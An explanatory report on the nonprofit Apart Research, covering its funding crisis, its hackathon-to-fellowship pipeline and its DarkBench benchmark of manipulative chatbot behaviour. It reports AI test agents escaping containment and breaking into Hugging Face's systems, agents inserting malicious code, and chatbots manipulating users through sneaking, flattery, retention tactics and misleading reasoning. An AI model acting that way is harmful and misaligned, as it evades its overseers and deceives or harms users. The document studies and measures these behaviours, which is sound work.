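# Apart Research: AI safety hackathons, fellowships and research

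## What is Apart Research, who runs it and who pays for it?

Apart Research is a small, remote nonprofit that works on AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Esben Kran, a Danish entrepreneur with a background in cognitive science, founded it in 2022. For most of its existence, Apart has mainly done field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of the people working in a field. More recently, it added its own research division, which studies harmful manipulation by AI.

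Apart's best-known activity is the Sprint, a weekend research hackathon that anyone can join, online or at a site run by a local group. Teams work on an AI safety problem for about 48 hours and hand in a report. The most promising teams can go on to the Apart Fellowship after a shorter intermediate program. The fellowship is a part-time remote program of about three to six months in which a team writes a research paper. As of October 2026, Apart Research's *About* reported totals of more than 50 Sprints and 8,700 participants.

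Apart has had only two to eight staff. In 2024 and 2025 it relied on a US fiscal sponsor called Ashgro. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives money and handles accounts for a project without its own charitable status.

### Founding and early growth

In a biography that Apart Research published, Kran traces the organization to a 2022 trip to the San Francisco Bay Area. He had studied cognitive science, worked as a data scientist and set up a brain-imaging lab at Aarhus University in Denmark, and he went to California to look for a way into the brain-computer interface industry. Talking there with AI safety researchers and entrepreneurs changed his estimate of when artificial general intelligence might arrive, as did noticing that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was already writing more than 15% of his code. He founded Apart soon afterwards.

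Apart's Danish origin therefore lies mostly in the people involved. Kran sat on the board of Effective Altruism Denmark, the national group of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He later listed Apart among the projects run by Danes in a comment on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The idea for Apart came out of conversations in California, and its hackathons were international early on.

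The hackathons began in November 2022 under the name Alignment Jams. About half a year later Apart asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money from donors. Of this, $35,000 was for a project manager, $10,000 for prizes and the rest for marketing, software and other costs. By then Apart had run 13 hackathons with over 900 participants in more than 30 locations, according to its *Six-month support for a Program Manager*. Kran was CEO and Fazl Barez, then finishing a PhD, was chief technology officer.

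The comments under that request give some idea of why early donors were interested. Renan Araujo had run one of the hackathons in April 2023 for Condor Camp, a program that looks for AI safety talent among Brazilian students. He wrote that finding good questions, speakers and mentors would have been too much work for Condor Camp alone, and that Apart had solved this problem. He was less sure about the quality of the projects, but did not think quality was the core of Apart's impact. Erin Robertson, who had hosted three of the events in London, also wrote that they took little effort to host.

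Apart had the equivalent of two full-time staff for much of 2023. When a reviewer of a later funding request asked why nobody else had paid for the work yet, Apart answered that the team had been too small to scale the programs or raise money seriously. The team had just grown to four, with one more person in the leadership and two half-time assistants.

That later request dates from the winter of 2023–24. Apart Research named Kran as director and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, a physicist by training, as co-director. Kran also used the title of co-director on the EA Forum, so the two seem to have shared the role roughly equally. Apart planned to bring in 1,000 new Sprint participants in the first half of 2024, double its previous rate, and to take on 30 fellows. It estimated that continuing its existing work would cost $164,000 for six months. Growth would cost another $84,000: $44,000 for two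 more staff, $30,000 for stipends to fellows and $10,000 for outside mentors.

### Where the money came from

Public records show where much of Apart's income up to early 2025 came from. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made two grants totaling $130,050 for four hackathons. This support dates to December 2022, a month after the first Alignment Jam, according to the text of a later grant reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*. The later grant was $161,280 for monthly hackathons.

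The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants funded mostly by the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, lists $294,000 for Apart in its 2024 round, with Ashgro as the receiving charity. Longterm Wiki's *Grant 8VuuKW2qgl* (2026) records a further $59,000 from ACX Grants, a program run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The wiki dates this award to February 9, 2024, but could confirm only that it was part of the 2024 round.

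| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $130,050 | December 2022 | Four hackathons |
| ACX Grants | $59,000 | 2024 round | Support for AI safety researchers |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $294,000 | 2024 round | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | $161,280 | January 2025 | Monthly hackathons |

These grants total $644,330. Nearly half, $291,330, came from Open Philanthropy for hackathons. Apart was also supported by the Long-Term Future Fund (a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement), the Foresight Institute and others, but these records don't include the amounts. Partner organizations also provided sponsorships and contract work, worth $1,000 to $20,000 per project in 2023.

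### The 2025 funding crisis

This money ran out in June 2025. Apart had appealed to the public for funding on Manifund, in a campaign that closed on June 30. Apart Research (2025) reported raising about $680,000 in the previous twelve months from three funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant and Open Philanthropy's January 2025 grant both fell within those twelve months, they made up about two-thirds of the total. With so few funders, Apart was vulnerable if any one of them changed its mind.

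Apart then asked for $954,800 to cover the next twelve months, about 40% more than it had just raised. The budget in Apart Research (2025) was mostly pay, which left little to cut except staff. Eight full-time staff would cost $691,200, or 73% by Apart's count, an average of $86,400 per position. Programs took 16%, mostly for travel to conferences, with only $54,000 for the direct costs of running them. The remaining 11% went to overheads such as software and office rent, including $47,600 for Ashgro's services.

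The appeal set four milestones:

- $120,000 would preserve Apart's position in the field and pay for work on automated tools, but Apart would have to cut staff and all of its programs.
- $238,700 was the minimum for continuing research and events, and would last three months.
- $477,400 would keep them going until the end of 2025.
- $954,800 would carry them into 2026.

Apart warned that without the money it would have to disband a team it had spent two and a half years building. This prompted a past hackathon participant, who had given Apart about $300 the previous December, to write a friendly EA Forum post titled *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* They asked whether Apart had abruptly lost grants from major funders, and if so why, why it seemed to have no cash reserve, and whether it had hired eight people too quickly, without the savings to sustain them. They also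 noted that the Manifund page had collected only $346, when Apart needed at least $10,000 there before it could receive anything.

Kran replied that the immediate cause was a rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund. Apart had been confident of a grant because it thought it had outperformed the last one, and it had not realized how short of money the fund was. He said Apart's application was the second-highest rated of those its grant investigator handled, and that the fund turned it down because of the size of the request. He also blamed slow replies from funders, which he called fairly normal in the field, and "somewhat limited engagement" from Open Philanthropy.

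Kran acknowledged Apart's own part in this. Apart had planned its size on the assumption that its funding would keep growing, as it had in 2023 and 2024, and had also expected funders to give more as AI capabilities advanced. Neither happened in 2025. Kran thought it might have been better to stay at the mid-2024 size for longer, though he added that the budget had not grown by more than 50% and that the speed of AI development was an argument for moving faster. He also said Apart had spent too little time with funders in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered their doubts before they decided, and had underrated personal stories as evidence in its applications.

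A restricted grant pays for one named project, while general support can go to salaries, management or whatever else the organization needs. Kran wrote that Apart had enough restricted funding for research, and that many foundations and companies offered it. General support for field-building came mainly from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This helps to explain how Apart could claim in its appeal to have "diversified our funding drastically" while also expecting to run out of money within weeks. Event sponsors and donated computing time spread the risk for a particular project but don't pay the staff who run the organization.

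The grant records fit this account reasonably well. Both of Open Philanthropy's awards were for hackathons, but Kran wrote that Apart spent most of its working hours on the fellowship and the program that leads up to it. Funders may have known Apart for its hackathons, even though these took the least time.

Kran's answer about the reserve is weaker. He explained why income fell short, but not why an organization that depended on so few funders had saved so little. The most likely explanation is that Apart spent what it raised on growth. He called the position "relatively normal" for nonprofits outside AI safety and said that other AI safety organizations faced similar funding cliffs, but didn't name any. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the donor's question about Apart.

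Another commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support from Apart and that other funders had followed. The commenter believed the same had happened to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, but a third participant disputed this. Kran said Open Philanthropy had "not pulled any funding" from Apart. It had given a few smaller grants that were pivotal for Apart but made up a minority of its income, and he found its reluctance to support Apart's growth hard to decipher. No one from Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in the thread, so only Apart's side is public.

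Donations also came in outside Manifund, and Apart kept the running total on its own website. Donors kept its programs running through the autumn, but Apart was about half the size it had budgeted for and back to its early 2024 staff numbers. In November 2025 it reported about four full-time staff, working at capacity, and said it had run five hackathons since June. It was again looking for money to hire a communications person (about $80,000), another research project manager ($90,000) and an engineer ($100,000).

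### New leadership and a turn to research

Apart's leadership changed around the time of the crisis. In its appeal, Apart listed Kran among its advisors, Hoelscher-Obermaier as research director and Jaime Raldúa Veuthey as research engineer. In a mid-2025 comment to a donor, Apart said Kran had become chairman of the board and was also interim CEO, whose main task was to find a successor. Kran was also building Seldon, a for-profit that Apart described as a sister organization. Hoelscher-Obermaier and Raldúa made up the rest of the leadership team, and Apart was reorganizing its staff and reviewing its priorities.

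By November 2025 Apart was calling Kran its previous CEO, and by October 2026 Raldúa, who had already been working at Apart, was CEO. Raldúa had done robotics research, worked as a software engineer and founded a consultancy that helped effective altruism organizations with technology and data. Kran is still on the board, with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, Mathias Kirk Bonde and Finn Metz, who had earlier advised Apart on operations and funding. Hoelscher-Obermaier is now a research advisor.

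Apart's mission has changed too. In the winter of 2023–24 it described its aim as reducing existential risk from AI, and its research covered the inner workings of models, safety evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves) and more conceptual questions. In 2025 Kran still described the research agenda as a search for neglected topics. In October 2026 Apart made harmful manipulation by advanced AI its main topic. This is roughly the risk that AI systems influence what people believe or do in ways that work against them. The Research Division is meant to define such risks, build tests for them, run the tests on advanced models and publish the results for researchers and those who oversee AI. Sprints and fellowships continue, but Apart now presents them as the second half of its work.

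The staff list suggests that this is more than a new slogan. Of the eight people on it, four have research or evaluation jobs in the area of the new division, and two run the Sprints and the fellowship. The others are Raldúa and an infrastructure engineer. Several of the researchers come from government testing and advisory work:

- Jerome Wynne developed evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body.
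- Lorenzo Pacchiardi spent three years on AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge and has advised the European Commission on putting the EU's AI Act into practice.
- Jaco Du Toit built tests of AI agents for the UK AI Security Institute.
- Akash Kundu was a first author of DarkBench, an earlier Apart paper on manipulative design in chatbots.

Of the six staff members Apart named in its 2025 appeal, only Raldúa is still on the staff. Apart used to mainly manage other people's research projects, but it now employs researchers to carry out its own. It gives no reason for the change on its *About* page. Kran said in 2025 that groups with a single technical agenda raise money more easily, so the new focus may help with the funding problem that nearly closed Apart. But he said this while defending Apart's decision not to specialize, and it would be a guess to say that money drove the change.

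Apart's 2026 funders are not public either. Its *About* page names none. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave Apart the largest grant in the public records, lists no grants to it in the 2025 or 2026 rounds, although the fund expected to distribute $63.64 million in the main round of 2026. The list covers only successful applications, so Apart may have been turned down or not applied. At the pay levels in the 2025 budget, eight full-time staff would cost about $690,000 a year.

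## How does a weekend project become a research paper?

A team usually needs four to eight months to turn a rough idea from a Sprint into a conference paper. That estimate comes from Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, which described the fellowships as of spring 2026. Most teams stop long before they reach a conference paper. Nobody can apply to the Apart Fellowship directly, so the report a team writes over the weekend is also its application.

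| Stage | Length | What participants receive | How Apart selects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | Two to three days | Talks, often computing credits, written feedback from judges | Anyone can sign up |
| Studio | Four to six weeks | Guides, feedback sessions, computing credits | Usually the top 5–20% of Sprint projects |
| Apart Fellowship | Three to six months | A project manager, research advisors, computing credits, conference travel | Usually about 40% of Studio participants |

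At these rates, roughly 2 to 8% of Sprint projects lead to a place in the Fellowship.

### The weekend

The AI Incident Response Sprint of September 2026 is an example of the first stage. Apart ran it with CeSIA, a French AI safety organization. Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Participants had three days to turn the public evidence about the break-in into methods that defenders and regulators could use, according to *AI Incident Response Sprint* (2026), allai.events' listing for the Toronto site.

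In all, 971 people signed up and 234 entries came in, according to *Eight reports, one bar*, a judge's account (Schipper, 2026). Most people work in teams, so if the average team had two or three members, between about half and three-quarters of those who signed up handed something in.

Signing up takes a few minutes. The form for Apart's December 2026 Sprint requires only a name, an email address and a location. An optional question about experience in AI safety includes "no prior experience" as an answer. Participants then choose a track, a group of related problems within the Sprint's theme. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), on the risks from large groups of AI agents, offered four tracks: building safe test environments, studying how agents organize themselves, strengthening the systems agents use to communicate, and overseeing agents.

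Teams get some help during the event. For a Sprint on AI governance in January 2026, Apart Research streamed talks from Wednesday to Friday evening and gave each team $400 in computing credits. ARENA (2025), a training program for AI safety engineers, offered teams the same amount at a hackathon it held with Apart in London.

Each team has until Sunday ends everywhere on Earth to upload a PDF report and a short summary, and to say whether it is interested in publishing the project. Code, slides and a recorded presentation are optional.

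### How judges score the reports

Each judge gives a report three scores from 1 to 5, for how much the project would matter if it worked, how soundly the team carried it out, and how clearly the team presented it. Judges are supposed to score these independently, so that an attractive PDF doesn't make the work look more rigorous.

The public rubric defines the scores. A 3 is "solid hackathon work", about what a competent team can do in a weekend. To get a 3 for execution, a team must also acknowledge the limitations of its work. A 5 is exceptional, and Apart expects no more than about 5 to 10% of projects to earn one on any criterion. With 234 entries, that would be about 12 to 23 projects per criterion.

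Judges also write a critique, which Apart passes on to the team without the judge's name. Apart aims to send feedback to every team, but it can't if an assigned judge doesn't file a review. It told judges to expect to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including the critique. At that rate, one judge would need two to three working weeks to review all 234 entries.

Schipper had eight reports and read seven in one long evening and the last the next day. He expected his standards to shift as he read, so he copied out the rubric word for word beforehand and asked the same questions of every report, with each question counting toward only one score. He also wrote a sentence on each project explaining what had earned its score and what had held it back.

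Before submitting the scores, Schipper ran a short script to compare the first four reports he had scored with the last four. The mean score had risen from 2.50 to 3.25 for presentation, from 2.50 to 3.00 for impact, and from 2.25 to 2.50 for execution. He took the jump in presentation as a warning that he had become more lenient. He reread the first four reports alongside what he had written about them and concluded that he had been too harsh on two.

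The averages alone don't prove that he became more lenient. A rise of 0.75 across four reports is only three points in total, and the later reports may have been clearer. The rereading is better evidence, because he was looking at the same reports again, but by then he suspected that he had been too strict. A second judge's scores for the same eight reports would have been a stronger test. We also can't tell from one judge's results how much other judges drift, or whether drift changes which teams win.

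Other judges probably have this problem too, since Schipper was more careful than most people would be. It matters most for teams near a cutoff, where half a point could decide whether they continue. Apart could reduce the effect by giving each report to several judges who read the reports in different orders.

### The Studio and the Fellowship

In 2023 Apart had only Sprints and the Fellowship. It added the Studio in late 2024 to learn more about teams before committing months of support to them.

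In the first stage of the Studio, invited teams had about two weeks to turn their Sprint report into a polished blog post. In *Blogpost*, its guide for these teams, Apart Research asked for less jargon, better charts, a comparison with the most similar earlier work, and more samples or an analysis of uncertainty. It warned them against trying to improve their methods at this stage, because they would probably take on too much. Apart's reviewers gave feedback on the posts and used them to decide which teams could continue. Teams could also publish their post and stop there.

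Those who stayed spent another four or five weeks on a formal research proposal, which they could use to apply for a grant. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes the program as self-driven, and the support was fairly light. Teams had templates and tutorials, and could book feedback sessions with staff on Discord, a chat platform. Apart Research's *Follow the Lab Agreement* required them to book at least one session, fill out a short progress form every week and have at least 10 hours a week available. Apart sometimes invited reliable people to join another team even if it had turned down their own proposal.

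The Fellowship gives teams much more attention. Each team has a research project manager and sets the agenda for a weekly meeting with its manager and mentors. Apart also provides computing credits, contributes to conference travel and helps teams apply for grants. Project managers provide most of the support, with less input from senior researchers, so that a shortage of mentors doesn't limit the number of teams. Fellows again work at least 10 hours a week, and more before submission deadlines. They are the lead authors of the resulting paper and submit it to a conference or one of its workshops, where reviewers decide whether to accept it.

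Fellows receive no stipend by default, although Apart sought money for stipends in early 2024. Apart designed the program to fit around a full-time job, and it reported that 74% of participants were working professionals and the rest were students.

### Why so few teams go on

In November 2025, Apart Research described its programs as a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit". It would rather concentrate its resources on the most promising people and projects than take everyone through to the end. People who leave after a Sprint or the Studio still have some research experience and a piece of work they can show.

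The costs help explain this. Apart estimated that a Sprint for 300 people cost about $12,500, or $42 per person. Supporting someone in the Studio cost about $1,000, and a place in the Fellowship about $5,000. For the cost of one Fellowship place, Apart could let about 120 people try AI safety research for a weekend.

This approach also lets Apart judge people by their work instead of their credentials. A physicist or a security engineer with no background in AI safety can get into the Fellowship with one good report. But a weekend contest favors people who work quickly and have the weekend free, and Schipper's experience suggests that the scores are noisy. The Studio gave Apart several more weeks of evidence before it committed to the expense of a Fellowship.

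Few projects got through, partly by design and partly because Apart was short of money and staff at the time. Only 45 people had taken part in the Studio since December 2024.

It is unclear whether the Studio still exists. Apart Research included it when describing its fellowships in spring 2026, but by October it presented its programs as Sprints and Fellowships only, and no job title on its staff list mentioned the Studio. The announcements for the November and December Sprints also say that selected teams continue through the Fellowship. This is weak evidence, because the January 2026 announcement also offered a fast track to the Fellowship, when the Studio was probably still running. Our best guess is that Apart has either dropped the Studio as a separate program or made it the first part of the Fellowship.

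### What partners and sponsors get

Apart runs many Sprints with a partner interested in the topic. The next one, on December 11–13, 2026, is about how to tell whether a person is steering an AI agent. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) gives the example of an agent that slips malicious code into an open-source project. If someone is directing the agent, investigators can contact that person or take legal action, but an agent acting on its own calls for a different response. Teams can collect real examples of agent activity, simulate agents, or build methods for telling the two cases apart. One suggested method is to look at timing, since a human-directed agent tends to act shortly after a person has had time to message it, while an autonomous one may follow a fixed schedule.

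The co-organizer is Abarian, a research lab that is building early warning systems for loss of control over AI. It will invite top teams to talk about jobs or fellowships, as will Apart, which is hiring a researcher on AI cyber threats. There are four sponsors:

- White Circle, which monitors and controls AI models for companies that use them.
- Redberry Labs, which tests AI agents for risks.
- Adaption, which has a platform for training custom models.
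- The AI Alignment Foundation, which funds alignment research.

The cash prizes come to $8,000 so far. Each participant also gets $500 in credits for Adaption's platform, and each member of a winning team gets another $1,000 in credits. Anyone who refers a friend receives the same amount the friend wins. Winners get a fast track to the Apart Fellowship, introductions to mentors and help toward a publishable paper. In January, the governance Sprint offered $2,000 in total prizes, along with fast tracks to a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and to job interviews at Lucid Computing, which works on verifying AI hardware.

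Some partners want a particular product. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, used Apart to produce hundreds of tasks for its evaluations and to look for people to hire. Apart Research argues that its programs suit problems like this one, where volume matters. An evaluation needs many different tasks, and many teams can each contribute a few. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, had participants try them.

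The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, needed material for a report on the risks of many AI systems interacting. Apart ran a Sprint for the foundation in 2023, with over 150 sign-ups and 21 submissions. Two projects contributed to the report and two became workshop papers. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, said the process was smooth despite tight deadlines and more people took part than he expected. Apart Research included his comment in a funding request, so it is unlikely to be typical of partners' views, but the use of submissions in the report is some evidence that the foundation got what it needed.

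BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, wanted help finding promising people around the world. Its Sprint with Apart in November 2025 had over 1,000 participants, and Apart called it the biggest AI safety hackathon to date. Sponsors including BlueDot and Halcyon Futures provided more than $20,000 in prizes. Fifteen local groups hosted participants in person, and BlueDot co-hosted the large sites in London and San Francisco.

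### Local hubs

Apart handles registration, prizes and judging for its in-person sites, known as local hubs, and the local group provides the rest, which can be modest. In July 2025, Trajectory Labs' *Apart Research Hackathon* (2025) offered participants in Toronto a coworking space and coffee, but no meals. For the same Sprint, AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart Research Sprint* promised lunch and snacks and opened its space for five hours each day of the weekend. The Los Angeles hub went further in November 2026, adding its own round of presentations, an audience vote and an extra $4,000 in prizes.

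A hub in Bogotá, one of 17 at a Sprint for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, published a more detailed account. The organizer was a political scientist with a full-time job who had never attended a hackathon and started preparing only six weeks ahead. Others helped with advice and logistics. Of the 179 people who applied, 33 turned up on Friday. By Sunday 24 were still working, and 12 of them stayed until 5 a.m. to finish. In total, 25 people submitted 11 reports.

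The hub cost about $3,430. Apart paid about $3,030 of this and AI Safety Colombia, the local group, paid the rest.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Seven meals and snacks | $1,594 |
| Rented house for three nights | $528 |
| Furniture, equipment and materials | $411 |
| AI tools | $329 |
| Travel support for participants | $306 |
| Advertising on LinkedIn | $177 |
| Local transport and other costs | $84 |

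This comes to $104 per person, but it leaves out the organizer's unpaid time and everything that Apart provided centrally.

Six speakers came to the house, including a former UN arms investigator and researchers who test language models for bias. They mentored the teams and gave talks around lunchtime, to avoid interrupting the work. Three more mentors were available online. The organizer believed that no other hub had experts on hand for the whole weekend.

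The Bogotá hub's teams won 2 of the 6 winning places and 2 of the 7 honorable mentions, out of 216 submissions. Apart had reserved three of the winning places for Latin America, so the overall rankings are a fairer comparison. Three of Bogotá's 11 projects were in the top 5% and six were in the top 20%. New Delhi, with 21 projects, had two in the top 20%. The mentors may explain Bogotá's results, but with so many applicants the hub may also have had stronger participants, and one weekend is not enough to tell which mattered more.

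The last day fell on a national election, which the organizer had not thought to prepare for. Follow-up was a larger problem. Participants wanted to keep working, but the organizer had only nights and weekends for follow-up, and wrote that time had been a tighter limit than either talent or money. The organizer had a reason to stress this, since the account ends with an appeal for funding to do the work full-time. The claim is still believable, because Apart depends on volunteers to run most of its hubs and to stay in touch with participants after they go home.

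### Partnered Fellowships and Grand Challenges

The Apart Fellowship is for teams with their own ideas. In a Partnered Fellowship, which lasts about 16 weeks, an outside organization or its mentors define the projects, and Apart handles recruitment, management and computing. Some Partnered Fellowships recruit through a dedicated Sprint and others take direct applications, so people can also join Apart's programs without a winning weekend project.

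One example is the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship, which Apart ran with Atlas Computing, a nonprofit. AI now writes a great deal of code, and the fellowship is about how to make sure that the code does what people intended. Fellows work on getting precise specifications out of vague or scattered documents, checking that those specifications are right, and testing programs against them. According to *Apply to Mentor Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship by May 5th* (2026), the schedule was:

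- late April to early May: mentors apply
- May 22–24: a Sprint on the same topics
- mid-June: projects begin
- July or August: teams present their progress
- August or September: final submissions, followed by a demo day

Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis* asked fellows for at least 8 hours a week and required no specific background. The fellowship was unpaid by default, but applicants could ask for a stipend if they needed one to take part.

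Apart Research also helped run the Heron AI Security Fellowship, which had stricter requirements and better pay. The four-month program was for experienced cybersecurity professionals, who didn't need a background in AI. Applicants ranked their top three projects from a list and could send a work sample. Fellows worked 8 to 30 hours a week and received $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they completed, according to *Heron AI Security Fellowship* (2025). They could also use shared workspaces in London, Tel Aviv and San Francisco.

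Between late October and December 2026, Apart added a third program, Grand Challenges, to its website menu alongside Sprints and Fellowships. The menu description, "research programs on hard open problems in AI safety", doesn't include how long the programs last, who can join or whether they pay. Apart's AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge of July 2025 had a similar name but was an ordinary weekend Sprint.

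## What research has come out of Apart?

Apart's best-known paper is DarkBench, a test of how often chatbots manipulate their users. It started at Apart's Sprints and led to much of Apart's current interest in manipulation. Apart's teams have also published work on how neural networks function internally, on AI and hacking, and on flaws in other people's safety tests.

### What DarkBench measures

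*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots for six dark patterns using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices that serve the provider rather than the user, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. The term comes from website and app design.

The team defined each pattern and wrote some example prompts by hand. Language models then generated more prompts in the same style, and the team reviewed these and reworded some of them. This produced 660 prompts, each designed to elicit one of the patterns. To test for brand bias, a prompt might ask which chatbot is best. To test for "sneaking", it might ask the model to correct the grammar of a strongly worded opinion, to see if the model also changes the opinion. The user retention prompts are written as if by people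 looking for friendship or emotional support. When one of these prompts asked to talk every day, Llama 3 70B agreed enthusiastically, while Claude 3 Opus replied that it couldn't commit to this.

Kran and colleagues gave the prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. They collected one answer to each prompt from each model, 9,240 in total. Three language models graded every answer. The table shows how often each grader found the pattern the prompt tested for.

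| Pattern | What the chatbot does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase or summarize | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| User retention | Tries to create a sense of friendship | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content on request | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presents itself as a person | 18% | 40% | 35% |
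| Brand bias | Favors its own company or products | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Bends the truth to reinforce the user's beliefs | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Average | | 32% | 43% | 48% |

The paper's main result is that dark patterns appeared in 48% of conversations, with averages for individual models ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. VentureBeat incorrectly reported in *Darkness rising* that Claude Opus did best in every category. Opus averaged 33%, and its rate for user retention was above average, at 84%.

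These rates don't measure how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use, because the team wrote the prompts to provoke bad behavior. The researchers also couldn't test the models with the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbot products, which might make dark patterns more or less common.

### How reliable are the results?

The 48% figure comes from GPT-4o's grading alone, although this isn't clear from the paper's main text. GPT-4o was the strictest of the three graders. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader, the figure would have been 32%.

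Three people also labeled 1,680 of the answers, so we can check the graders against them. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Between GPT-4o and the human labels, it was 0.96 for harmful generation. It was lowest for sneaking, at 0.42, which was also the pattern GPT-4o flagged most often.

Kran and colleagues don't report how often the human annotators found a dark pattern, but we can estimate it from three of their statistics: how often each grader agreed with the humans, what share of the humans' positive labels the grader also gave, and how far the two sets of positive labels overlapped. We estimate that the humans found dark patterns about 35% of the time overall and slightly over 50% of the time for sneaking. The same calculation gives about 47% overall for GPT-4o, close to its published rate, so the estimate is probably sound.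 By human judgment, then, GPT-4o overcounted the dark patterns these prompts produced.

The comparison between models is more reliable. All three graders gave the four Claude models the lowest averages and GPT-3.5 Turbo the highest, alone or tied with Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues found some signs that graders rated models from their own family more favorably, such as Gemini's relatively lenient ratings of brand bias in Google's models. But this doesn't explain why the GPT-4o and Gemini graders also rated Claude best.

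A harder problem is that some categories on the list may not be manipulation. Harmful generation mostly measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. If a user asks for an essay promoting starvation diets and gets one, the chatbot has done something harmful, but it hasn't steered the user. Removing this category would barely lower GPT-4o's average, to 47%. User retention matters more because it has one of the highest rates. A warm reply to someone who has had a terrible day could count as an attempt to create a sense of friendship, even if most people would call it kind.

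The paper's claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products also goes further than the evidence, because the test measures what models write and can't show why they write it. GPT-4 had the highest rate of brand bias, at 64%, but it was also one of the best models available in 2024, so some of its favorable comparisons may have been accurate.

### What later tests found

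In *DarkBench+*, Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark and ran it on nearly 40 models. The team, based mainly at China People's Police University, criticized the original for missing important kinds of manipulation, ignoring the risks of models that show their reasoning, and working in only one language.

Their version has 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, sorted into ten categories. The new categories include taking advantage of a user's admitted lack of knowledge and avoiding a difficult question while appearing to answer it. Two more apply only to reasoning models, which can present a misleading chain of reasoning to make a conclusion look more trustworthy. Liu and colleagues also changed the grading, with three models voting on each answer and human experts checking a sample.

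The average rate in English was 28.9%, compared with 48% in DarkBench. Models that appear in both studies also scored much lower on the new test, so the gap isn't evidence that chatbots improved. GPT-4o scored 55% on DarkBench and 20% on the new test, and Llama 3 70B scored 61% and 30%. The two studies used different prompts, categories and graders, any of which could explain the gap. User retention, the second most common pattern in DarkBench, ranked first in the new study, at 75% in English. As in DarkBench, Claude models had the lowest overall rates in English.

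Both benchmarks score single replies, but manipulation can also build up over a conversation. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 multi-turn scenarios, and an AI judge scored each conversation for 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek v3.2 scored highest for manipulation. All four also rank high in general ability, so more capable models may manipulate more, though GPT-5.4 is second in the same ability ranking and was not among the four.

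Another test, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), found that a model's rank on one task doesn't carry over to others, and that the most extreme rates of manipulation occurred only when prompts explicitly permitted it. This is a serious limitation for DarkBench, because a low score is some evidence of how a model answers short, leading questions but may not be a good guide to how it would behave as a salesperson or negotiator.

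### From DarkBench to the research division

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques. Apart says DarkBench led the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, to invite Kran to provide technical assistance on manipulation evaluations. Apart has not explained what he advised or what the office did with his advice. Apart also lists Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute among the users of its work, without giving details.

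Apart Research has since set up a research division that continues this line of work, but the division does not seem to have published any results of its own yet.

For now, DarkBench is the best public evidence of what Apart can do on this topic, but it is getting old. All 14 models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. DarkBench also counted manipulative replies without testing whether they changed what anyone believed or did. The division will need to show that it can measure manipulation in longer conversations and in AI agents, preferably with evidence about the effect on people.

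### How a Sprint project became DarkBench

DarkBench also shows how a project can develop after a Sprint. Kran and colleagues trace the work to Apart's Sprints in their acknowledgments. An early step was *Seemingly Human: Dark Patterns in ChatGPT*, a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues. *Benchmarking Dark Patterns in LLMs*, by Nguyen, Kundu and Jawhar, built on this with 392 questions, which they ran on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. They had the two models grade their own answers and each other's.

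The final paper added a lot:

- The number of prompts grew from 392 to 660.
- The number of models grew from two to 14.
- Three separate graders replaced the two models that had graded themselves and each other.
- Human annotators checked a sample of the grades.

The team also experimented with nine dark patterns before settling on six. Apart paid for computing, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported the work. The team found the question in a weekend, but most of what makes the final paper convincing came after the early version, when comparing companies and checking the graders took much longer.

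DarkBench began at a hackathon and appeared in April 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. dblp's bibliography of the conference, *13th ICLR 2025* (2025), lists it as an oral, meaning that the organizers selected it for a talk. Apart has mistakenly described this as the top 1.8% of accepted papers. ICLR (2025) received 11,603 submissions, accepted 3,704 and had 213 orals, so the orals were 1.8% of submissions and 5.8% of accepted papers.

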